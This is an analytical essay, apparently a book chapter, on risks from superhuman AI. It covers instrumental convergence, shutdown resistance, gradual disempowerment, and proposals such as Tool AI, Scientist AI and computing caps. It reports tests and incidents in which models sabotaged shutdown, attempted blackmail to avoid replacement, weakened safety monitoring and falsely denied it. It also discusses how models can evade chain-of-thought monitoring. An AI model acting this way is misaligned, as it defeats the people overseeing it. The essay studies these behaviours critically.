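The third step rests on two ideas from Bostrom's (2012) paper on the motivation of artificial agents. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence would not be kind just because it is intelligent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. For example, a machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to cure cancer would both benefit from more computers.

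A small calculation shows why a machine might resist shutdown. Suppose an agent achieves its goal with probability p if it keeps running, and that people will otherwise switch it off early with probability s. If it disables the switch, they notice and stop it anyway with probability d. Its chances of success are:

switch left alone: (1 − s) × p

switch disabled: (1 − d) × p

An agent that cares only about its goal should disable the switch whenever d is smaller than s. If s is 10%, a clumsy agent that people would catch 90% of the time should leave the switch alone, but a more skilled agent with the same goal, caught only 1% of the time, should disable it. Good behaviour in a weak system is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

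This reasoning does not apply to an agent that also cares about obeying people, which is the kind of agent alignment is meant to produce. It also matters less for small tasks, because an agent that has to book a hotel by Friday gains almost nothing from a second data centre.

Researchers have seen models resist shutdown in tests. In 2025 the safety group Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 a series of mathematics problems and warned it that the machine would soon switch off. The model sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it sabotaged the program in only 7. The drop suggests that o3 was mostly putting the task ahead of an unclear warning and had no strong drive to survive, but any refusal of a direct instruction to allow shutdown is unacceptable.

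Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic ran a more elaborate test for *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). A model working for a fictional company read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left it few other options, and a model that suspects a test may be acting out a story. But in one version, they sorted the runs by whether Claude said the situation was real or a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in under 7% of those where it said it was a test.

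There are now cases outside such tests. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had found two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing this. OpenAI said the cause could be benign over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Over-persistence would be less sinister than a wish to escape oversight, but it would weaken the monitoring just as much.

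### Whether the machine would win

Bensinger and colleagues support the fourth step with the example of Go, where programs went within about a year from never having beaten a professional to never losing to the best ones. But as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, capability alone does not bring power. Both players in Go see the whole board and have the same number of moves, whereas in a conflict with AI, people would start with control of the power stations and armies and the ability to cut off the electricity.

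People may not be able to keep AI out, though. Pachocki expects agents to be able to enter all but the most secure computer systems, and to find ways to cooperate with, trick or blackmail people. An AI with money and an internet connection could hire people to do physical tasks.

People would also have other AI systems to help them. Systems that were reliable and about as capable as the one that had gone wrong could help contain it, though they might share its faults if they had been built with the same methods. The fourth step is therefore very plausible if a single system is far ahead of everything else, but much less certain if many systems have similar ability. Which of these happens depends partly on how fast AI improves itself.

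### Pinker's reply

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks most stories of AI doom are "preposterous". He repeated the word in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, written in September 2026 after Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a much longer essay from that November, Pinker (2026) argues that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate and that engineers make technology safe by correcting its faults.

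The editor's introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his complaint that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Natural selection produced the desire for conquest in some humans, and a machine with a different history need not share it.

Pinker is right that an AI need not want to dominate, but his opponents agree. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) states that there is no reason to expect artificial agents to have human motives such as a lust for power, then adds that more resources help with nearly all goals. The calculation about the off switch also does not assume a wish to dominate. Pinker's point is more useful against the idea that a machine must pursue one goal without limit. People pursue their goals within limits, and engineers could try to build machines that do the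 same. The second step raises the question of whether they can succeed.

Like Brock, Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity. He adds that any intelligent system has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answers that his own argument relies only on the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He says that models which translate better also tend to write better poems and make better forecasts. He also points out that Pinker doubted in 2022 and 2023 that such models would improve much.

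AI's uneven results support Pinker's objection, but they offer limited reassurance. As Pachocki puts it, a system only has to surpass people in enough ways to be dangerous.

The second point is stronger. Early aeroplanes killed many of their pilots, and engineers studied the wreckage and built better ones. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker mocked the idea that people clever enough to build a superintelligence would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. OpenAI made some corrections in 2026, pausing part of its training and tightening its internal security after the attack on Hugging Face. However, the attack came from agents that OpenAI was testing.

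Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people can't learn from a mistake that kills them all. Scher and colleagues add that the hardest alignment problems may appear only in systems so capable that nobody could recover from a failure. Correction works well if dangerous behaviour appears gradually, in systems still weak enough to stop, but badly if a system behaves well until it is too strong to stop. Neither side can yet show which will happen, but the incidents so far are mildly encouraging because the agents misbehaved while people could still respond.

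In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical account of the exchange, Robbins (2026) writes that Alexander puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 25–30%, and that Pinker dismisses such numbers as "moods with decimal points". Nobody can calculate this probability from past cases, since there are none. But refusing to give a number doesn't make the risk small, and anyone deciding whether to create superhuman AI still has to judge it. Robbins also notes that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it.

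### Pachocki's warning

People can only correct the faults they notice, and Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI was becoming less able to notice them. Its main method for doing so is chain-of-thought monitoring. People or other AI systems read the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before answering, and look for bad plans. OpenAI scores the result but tries never to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training doesn't directly teach the model to hide such plans.

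Pachocki says that monitoring models' written reasoning works less well than it did. One reason is that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise, so the boundary between the two has blurred. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down. Pachocki hopes to repair the method, partly by training monitors that also read the numbers inside the network.

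Pachocki concludes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. The warning carries some weight because it comes from someone whose company profits from going fast. But Kahn finds a circular argument in it. Pachocki's best reason for quickly training much smarter models is that people need them as a defence against other AI, which makes more powerful AI the remedy for powerful AI. This argument justifies using today's best models to fix security flaws. It is less convincing as a reason to build the next generation, because the models each lab builds for defence are also models that other labs have to defend against.

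Worry about human extinction from AI clearly isn't confined to people who sell AI products. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without ties to a company. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Alexander uses the survey to answer critics who suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to advertise their products. The researchers may be no better at predicting such outcomes than they were at predicting progress in mathematics.

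### Whether intelligence endangers its owners

The August 2026 paper *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* by Klotz (2026) finds the danger in general intelligence itself, so that even a perfectly aligned system would have it. Klotz argues as follows:

1. Species without general intelligence have lasted far longer than ours. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years and *Homo sapiens* for about 300,000.
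2. Intelligence has not helped animals through mass extinctions. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small, to eat many things, and to live in burrows or water.
3. Only a generally intelligent species has created threats to its own existence, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases.
4. So general intelligence may shorten a species' life, and anyone who wants to build more of it should have to show that the risks are manageable.

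The first comparison is unfair. Horseshoe crabs are a group of species, and Klotz picks the groups that lasted longest. Well over 99% of all species that ever lived have died out, nearly all of them without general intelligence. Our species is a single case and has not died out yet, and Klotz accepts that 300,000 years is too short to judge.

He also cites a finding that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters. None of this applies to software, which people can copy in minutes.

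The evidence from mass extinctions has a similar problem, since no dinosaur could have understood what an asteroid was. Klotz concedes this but considers it speculative that a cleverer species would do better. That idea became less speculative in 2022, when NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit.

The third claim is the most interesting, but it isn't quite true. Cyanobacteria, which Klotz praises for lasting about three billion years, filled the air with oxygen that was poisonous to much of the life around them. Some geologists think this also set off an ice age that covered most of the planet. The bacteria survived, but they had endangered themselves without any intelligence.

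The remaining argument is simpler and doesn't depend on evolution. Knowledge used to cure diseases can also be used to create them, so a machine that made discoveries much faster would bring both cures and weapons sooner. Alignment would help only if everyone with access to the machine also had good intentions, or if the machine refused to help those who did not.

### Losing influence without a revolt

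*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI system ever rebelled. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's help. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create them and pass them on. If AI can do all of this more cheaply, these institutions will need fewer people and have less reason to serve those they no longer need.

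Kulveit and colleagues compare states funded by AI to states funded by oil. A government that gets its money from oil depends less on its citizens' work and often listens to them less. If most tax revenue came from ten AI companies, a government would mainly have to please those companies. Oil has not had this effect in Norway, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found any.

This outcome can happen without anyone wanting it. A company whose managers insist on checking every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a country that keeps its economy under close human control may fall behind its rivals. Losses in one area also make it harder for people to resist losses in another, because people with less money have less political influence.

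AI has begun to replace human work. According to Kahn, OpenAI said publicly in September that its research staff used 3.1 working days of agent labour for each working day of their own. But people still set the company's research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These figures show AI doing more of the work, which is only the first stage of the process Kulveit and colleagues describe.

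Ownership and voting rights depend on courts, police and officials to enforce them, and AI might be doing those jobs too. People who kept their votes and owned shares in the machines might live very well on the income, but they might not be able to keep either. Aligned systems could warn people that they were losing power and help them agree on rules to prevent it, but the warning would be useful only if people could still act on it.

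Some people in the industry seem to have accepted this future. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball says that people in AI largely expect it to take growing control of companies and governments, and that they agree on this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI lab who expected a benevolent AI to rule over people permanently. The employee did not prefer this outcome, but thought it much better than everyone dying. Believing that this future is inevitable can help bring it about, because people are less likely to work against something they think they cannot stop.

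### Power for whoever controls it

A superhuman AI that obeyed its owners perfectly would solve the alignment problem but could make tyranny easier. Every ruler so far has needed people to carry out orders, and those people have sometimes refused. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, and their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, an order that obedient machines would have carried out.

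The same applies to companies. Pachocki expects that a few people with a large computer will be able to do what once took thousands of experts. Those experts could resign, go to the press or talk, which limited what their employers could get away with.

According to the dominance doctrine, this power could be total. Amadori and colleagues describe how a developer with a small lead might use AI to speed up its research until no one could catch up, then use the resulting weapons to disarm every rival. They add that even a country that won such a race might not remain internally stable. In late 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level on Epoch's index, so there was little sign of one developer pulling away. But a small lead could matter much more if research became self-accelerating.

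Several competing systems would reduce this danger but make gradual disempowerment and loss of control harder to prevent, because competition rewards those who take fewer precautions. A single well-run international project would make those two problems easier to prevent but increase this danger, and no arrangement avoids all three entirely.

### Purpose, judgement and Weizenbaum

People might also lose their sense of purpose if machines did everything better. This worry is easy to overstate, since chess became more popular after computers surpassed the world champion, and many retired people are happy. Unlike people who had never been needed for anything, though, retired people can look back on work that somebody needed, and most still have others who depend on them.

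There is better evidence that people lose skills when they rely on AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without AI, they found precancerous growths in 22% of examinations, down from 28% before the clinics introduced it. The patients examined before and after may have differed, so the study does not prove that AI caused the drop, but if it did, the doctors lost skill within months. People who could no longer judge a machine's advice would have no real control over it, even if they had the formal right to reject it.

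The historian Yuval Noah Harari goes further, fearing that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Few people understand finance now, but some do, and the rest can ask them.

An older argument is that machines should not make some decisions even if they could make them well. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, which a machine can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement. In his view, human judgement comes from having a body, growing up among other people and knowing loss. He thought a computer's intelligence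 would always be alien to such concerns, however great it became, and that nobody should replace a judge or a psychiatrist with a computer.

The usual objection to Weizenbaum's position is that it could hurt the people it is meant to protect. If a program made fewer wrongful convictions than human judges, refusing to use it would send more innocent people to prison. He also assumes that a machine could never understand human concerns, which is harder to take for granted now that models learn from so much human writing.

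Part of his case holds without that assumption. The value of some decisions depends on who makes them. A computer might one day predict an election result perfectly, but people would not accept the prediction in place of the vote. Likewise, a person on trial can demand reasons from someone who is bound by the same laws. Medical diagnosis is different, because a patient mainly wants the right answer.

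### The dispute of November 2026

This distinction became a public argument on 25 November, when Axios published Madison Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026). Citing people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, Mills wrote that some of the company's employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. As in the case for self-driving cars, the reasoning is that once AI demonstrably prevents more deaths than people do, refusing to let it decide looks irrational or even unethical.

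Mills also collected public remarks by Amodei. In February, Amodei said that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." He suggested that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people. He also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

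Rivals had already objected to the general idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In Mills's second report, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Amodei distinguishes letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often supports. He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Axios stood by its reporting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

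His distinction is good, and some of those remarks fit it. Driving is a task, and we can count accidents to see whether a machine does it better. Deciding who deserves what share of a country's wealth is government, and there is no agreed measure of doing it well. The 2024 passage is therefore hard to reconcile with his answer, though he offered it as a possibility, not a plan. His complaint about his rivals is also partly fair, because Meta and OpenAI are automating much the same work as Anthropic. Kulveit and colleagues would add that the distinction may not last, because an AI that takes over enough separate tasks inside a ministry is governing, even if nobody decided that it should.

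### Consent

In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. The complaint is strongest when the developers think the danger is large. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. Even a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths.

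The risk of extinction from superhuman AI is harder to justify than the risks we ordinarily impose on one another without asking. Every driver might kill a pedestrian who never agreed to the danger, but that risk is tiny, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and elected governments set speed limits and make drivers carry insurance. No insurer could compensate anybody for extinction, and no legislature has voted to accept the risk. Some of the harm has also already fallen on outsiders, as Newport points out in his complaint about the race.

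Requiring everyone's agreement would go too far, since one person could then block anything. It would also ignore the people superhuman AI might save, such as someone dying of cancer, who has not consented to a delay either. This concern is behind Bostrom's timing model. Many people think it is worse to endanger someone than to fail to rescue them, which would favour waiting. Either way, the conflict between those superhuman AI might endanger and those it might save is a reason for the public to make the decision, rather than the companies.

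Polls suggest that most Americans would choose to delay or prevent superhuman AI. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought developers should not create superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never create it, while 5% favoured fast development without regulation. In September 2023 YouGov polled about 1,100 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, which also wants stricter rules, and 63% said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence.

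The two results agree, but the wording of the questions matters. The 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe, and few would openly favour an unsafe machine. Neither question mentioned a cure for cancer or a longer life. The groups that paid for the polls also wanted the answers they got. Two American samples don't represent the other 96% of the world's people, who would face the same risk.

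Questions about today's AI are a poor substitute for questions about superhuman AI. Castro cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their own community, but 77% were worried about electricity prices, so many opponents may have been thinking about their bills. A better poll would describe the possible benefits and the range of expert estimates of the risk, then ask how much risk people would accept and who should decide. Even so, the polls so far make it hard for any company to claim that the public has agreed to what it is doing.

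## Seeking the benefits with narrower or limited systems

Several researchers think people could get most of the benefits of superintelligence from AI systems that lack at least one of the properties that make it dangerous. If they are right, people do not face the all-or-nothing choice that arguments about superhuman AI can suggest, between accepting the danger and giving up the cures. The researchers disagree about which property to leave out.

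### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), of the Future of Life Institute, argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines autonomy, generality, and intelligence. Autonomy means carrying out multi-step tasks with little human oversight. Generality means handling a wide range of tasks, including some the system was never trained to do. Intelligence means matching human experts at whatever the system does best. A financial trading bot has autonomy, GPT-4 has generality, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, has intelligence. People have all three, so a machine that did too could replace them completely.

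Aguirre calls the controllable systems short of that point "Tool AI", and he wants companies to build a lot of it. His legal rules would push them in that direction. Anyone who built or ran a system strong in all three properties would be liable for any harm it did, even if they had been careful. Developers could escape this by showing that their system was weak, narrow, unable to do much without a person, or reliably controllable. The licensing rules also get stricter as properties accumulate:

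| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on the risk and the use |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
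| Above either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre writes that systems with all three properties must not be built, but the rules in his appendix are slightly looser. They would let a developer build such a system if it stayed below the computing caps and the developer first guaranteed that the risk of major harm was acceptably small. Nobody knows how to give that guarantee for a highly capable general agent, so for now the rule would work much like a ban.

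### His limits on computing power

Autonomy and intelligence are hard to measure, so Aguirre adds two caps on computation, which is fairly easy to count: 10²⁷ FLOP for all the computation that goes into a model's output, and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running the model. The first cap is about 170 times the computation needed to train a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, and in March 2025 it was more than anyone had used. The total includes computation done by any other model that produced training data, so a company couldn't get around the cap by training a small model on a large model's answers.

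The second cap limits how fast a system can compute. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to process text at human speed, so the cap would let it run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. But OpenAI's o3 probably used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in an early version of the ARC-AGI test, which people solve in 10 to 100 seconds. At the cap, o3 would take about as long. The cap would do little to slow quick answers, but it would hold the most compute-intensive reasoning of early 2025 to roughly human speed.

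Aguirre would enforce the caps through the chips, since one company makes the machines that etch them and another manufactures most of them. Chips could be designed to connect only to approved chips, or to stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their permission. Timing a chip's reply to a signal could also show roughly where it is. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres away.

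Better algorithms would weaken the caps. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for the same image recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models improved at that rate, what takes 10²⁷ FLOP now would take about 10²⁵ in five years (2.5⁵ ≈ 98). He accepts that a fixed cap would then not stay useful for long, and would let an international agency lower it. He also calls computation a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk.

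### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, proposes building AI that is intelligent and general but not autonomous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing any goal in the world. The system was a research plan when the paper came out, and in June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to work on it.

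The system would have two parts. A world model takes in observations and generates theories that might explain them. An inference machine then takes a question, with its context, and gives the probability that each answer is true, along with reasons that a person can ask it to expand. The paper contains no equations, but the standard way to combine theories like this is:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory, question)

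The sum runs over all the theories, and each counts in proportion to its probability given the data.

This averaging is especially useful when the system checks other AI systems. Suppose an agent proposes to change the settings of a power station, and the Scientist AI has to estimate the chance of serious harm. One theory, with a probability of 90%, puts the chance at 0.1%. Another, with a probability of 10%, puts it at 30%. Together they give:

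0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.031

If people set the acceptable risk at 1%, the guardrail blocks the action. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would allow it. Scientists could also use these probabilities to choose experiments, because experiments are most informative when the leading theories predict different results.

Bengio and colleagues propose several ways to stop an AI system from acquiring goals. It would learn to explain what people say and do instead of imitating them, since imitation can teach a model to deceive. Its training would not depend on how its answers changed the world. It could also answer questions as if it did not exist. Otherwise, its forecast of an election might influence the vote, and training might favour forecasts that came true only because people had read them.

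They also argue that more computation would make the system safer, because its training has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and a network with more computation should get closer to it. That is reasonable in the ideal case, but real networks only approximate the solution. Nobody has shown that the remaining errors would be harmless, and an agent that keeps trying could find them. If a guardrail misses one harmful action in 1,000 and the agent tries 1,000 independent variations, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%, compared with about 1% if people stop the agent after ten attempts.

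### Drexler's services

The engineer Eric Drexler would limit the job each system does. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do a defined task with limited resources and time. One service might translate documents while others design circuits, check the designs for faults or develop new services. Together they could provide superintelligent abilities without anyone needing to build a single agent with lasting goals of its own. Translation, for example, requires wide knowledge of the world, but the job ends when the text is finished.

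Drexler's services can take actions, unlike a Scientist AI, so their safety depends on how tightly people define each task. Aguirre cites the services model as a way to build a capable system from parts that are each far from AGI. Since 2019, though, developers have mostly found it easier to train one general model and use it for everything. They can still give each copy a small task and a deadline, but the operator sets those limits and can remove them.

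### Suleyman's humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, wants to limit both the domains AI systems work in and their autonomy. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he describes systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific". Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft would accept less than maximum capability to keep people in control.

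Suleyman's main example is a system that correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of difficult published medical cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. This comparison exaggerates the system's advantage because the doctors worked without colleagues or reference books. The system is also less narrow than it looks, since it got its best results by directing o3, a general-purpose model, to act as a panel of doctors. Suleyman also wants to give everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, act and be productive, which is a very broad range of tasks.

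Microsoft has since moved further towards general systems. In June 2026 it released seven models. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) presents one of them as a step towards humanist superintelligence and praises its mathematics and programming. eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes Suleyman's aim to train models "at the absolute frontier". Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, expects the computation used for frontier models to grow another thousandfold in three years. Aguirre put the leading models of early 2025 at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Even from that level, a thousandfold increase would reach 10 to 100 times his cap, so the two plans are incompatible, although both promise AI that stays under human control.

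In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its AI models (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that the code puts predictable control ahead of all-purpose superintelligence. Models may not resist shutdown, expand their own goals or hide what they do, and the same limits apply to any agents they direct. Microsoft plans to use the finished code from 2027. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026), it will cover only the company's in-house models.

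The code mostly restricts how a model may use its abilities, whereas a narrow system has fewer abilities to begin with. AlphaFold, for example, cannot resist shutdown because it has no way to act. A general agent might have many ways to resist, so its developers have to train it not to. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that such training is still unreliable.

### A protein predictor and a research agent

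AlphaFold takes the sequence of amino acids in a protein and predicts where its atoms will be, with a confidence score for each part. Working out one structure in a laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind has published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. By Aguirre's figures, training AlphaFold took about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is about one hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4 and one five-millionth of his cap.

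To develop a drug, though, researchers also have to choose which protein to target, design a molecule that affects it, interpret confusing laboratory results and run trials. Other narrow programs can suggest molecules. Choosing the target may require connecting genetics, patient records and a forgotten paper from another field, and generality seems to help with that. For example, a structure predictor could not have suggested using CRISPR to edit genes.

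Companies already sell AI systems that provide more general help. TechRadar's *‘We need an AI that places humanity first’* describes Microsoft Discovery, whose agents generate hypotheses and test them in a continuous loop.

As a made-up example of how much the difference might matter, suppose a drug takes ten years to develop: one to find the protein's structure, three for other research decisions, and six for laboratory work and trials that no AI can shorten.

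| Help from AI | Years needed |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| A structure predictor that makes the first year unnecessary | 9 |
| Several narrow tools that also let people make the other decisions twice as fast | 7.5 |
| A general agent that makes those decisions ten times as fast | 6.3 |

The narrow tools would save about two thirds as much time as the general agent. But if the other decisions took eight years and the laboratory work and trials only one, the narrow tools would cut the total to five years and the general agent would cut it to 1.8. How much people lose by avoiding general agents therefore depends on whether thinking or experiments slow research more, which Amodei and Mukunda also disagree about.

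Some tasks that look narrow need generality. Aguirre points out that driving is nominally one task, but a car needs wide knowledge of the world to do it reliably. A task that needs generality may still need little autonomy. Claude is a general model, but Alpöge guided its approach to the Riemann hypothesis and a computer checked every step of the proof. This arrangement is close to what Aguirre would allow, although the model can also work as an agent.

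### Whether agents would outcompete tools

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools because an agent does not have to wait for a person, and because a system that can choose its own data, experiments and calculations will learn more than one that only answers questions.

The delay can be large. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and a person spends 30 seconds checking each one, an hour of the agent's work takes more than eight hours to check.

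Bengio and colleagues' partial answer is a trustworthy guardrail. If it cleared 99% of those actions, a person could check the remaining ten in five minutes, and the agent would be nearly as fast as an unsupervised one. This would make agents safer to use, but it wouldn't remove the reason to build them. Aguirre answers that the law can change which systems are profitable. An uncontrolled agent is less attractive if its maker has to pay for everything it damages, and caps on computation would make it more practical to build systems from parts that people understand.

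These replies are convincing only if the rules exist and companies obey them. Branwen's argument is a strong reason to expect an unregulated market to produce agents, and the market of 2026 has done so. But the argument doesn't show that tools can't deliver useful medicine or science.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

A more technical objection is that a good predictor is already most of an agent. Someone can list the possible actions, ask the predictor how likely each one is to achieve a goal, carry out the best one and then ask again:

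next action = the action with the highest P(goal achieved | action)

A short program can run this loop. The predictor has no goal, but the combined system pursues whatever goal its user chose.

Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to be poor at planning, or building question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do. Either change would make the system less useful. His definition of autonomy also includes systems that people can easily make autonomous. This is sensible because it stops a company from avoiding the rules by leaving that step to its customers. But it would also put many of the powerful general question-answering systems he hopes to keep into his strictest permitted category.

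Bengio and colleagues propose that a second copy of the Scientist AI check answers and withhold any whose influence on the world would break ethical guidelines. This could work while a responsible owner runs the system, but a thief who copied the weights could run them without the second copy.

Developers may also build a general system without meaning to. Aguirre notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict text and it acquired many unintended skills, because predicting text well requires them. AlphaFold learned from proteins and has stayed narrow. Accidental generality is therefore mainly a problem for systems that learn from a wide range of human writing. A Scientist AI would probably be one of them, since it has to understand people to foresee how an action might hurt them. Bengio and colleagues want it to be general and worry only that it might also acquire hidden goals. Their precautions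 are plausible, but nobody has tested them on a system with superhuman abilities.

### Losing ground by holding back

Suleyman admits that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster and operate more freely, which he calls a collective action problem. His own company, Microsoft, has faced a similar problem. Fortune (2025) reports that its earlier contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI itself and capped the computation it could use to train a model. Suleyman called the cap "a big limitation". The case shows that a clear limit on computation can restrain even one of the world's largest companies, but also that such a limit is unwelcome when competitors don't share it, since Microsoft announced its superintelligence team once it was free to do so. Microsoft had been able to use OpenAI's models in the meantime, but a country facing a hostile rival might not have that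 option.

Aguirre replies that the race is not worth winning, because a superintelligence would take power from whoever built it. In his view, an American race with China would only decide which country lost power to a superintelligence first. If he is right, each government has a selfish reason to stop. But a government that expects to control its own system will disagree, so his argument would persuade only leaders who already accept that control would fail. He therefore also wants an agreement between the United States and China, with checks on chips so that neither has to trust the other.

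Aguirre's last argument is that if people wait until they can build superintelligence safely, almost everyone will still enjoy the rewards, whereas a failure could be permanent. The claim that almost everyone would still benefit is roughly true for a short wait. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die in ten years, or 7 to 8% of those now alive, and superhuman AI would not have saved all of them. Over fifty years the figure would exceed three billion. Aguirre accepts that slower cures are a real loss, though narrow medical systems would reduce it.

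## Rules proposed for superhuman AI

Governments have to decide what to do about superhuman AI while people still disagree about whether it will arrive soon and whether anyone should want it. Waiting for agreement means letting companies keep building AI.

### Preparing for something that may never come

A rough calculation shows how likely superhuman AI has to be before preparing for it makes sense. Let p be the probability that it arrives in the next decade or two, and D the damage it would then do to a society that had done nothing. Preparing costs C and prevents a fraction r of the damage. On average, the benefit exceeds the cost if:

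p × r × D > C, which means p > C / (r × D)

The numbers in this table are invented, with D set at $10 trillion.

| Measure | Cost | Share of damage prevented | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, tests and emergency plans | $20 billion | 10% | 2% |
| A long pause in frontier development | $1 trillion | 40% | 25% |

Someone who puts the probability at 5% should support the first measure and oppose the second, while someone who puts it at 50% should support both. People who disagree widely about when superhuman AI will arrive can therefore still agree on modest preparations.

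The formula becomes unreliable when D includes human extinction. There is no agreed value for extinction, and a large enough D justifies any measure at any probability, so the same reasoning would justify enormous spending against every imaginable catastrophe. The quality of the evidence for p and r therefore matters. There is now a fair amount of evidence for p but much less for r, which could even be negative if a pause stopped careful developers and left careless ones in the lead.

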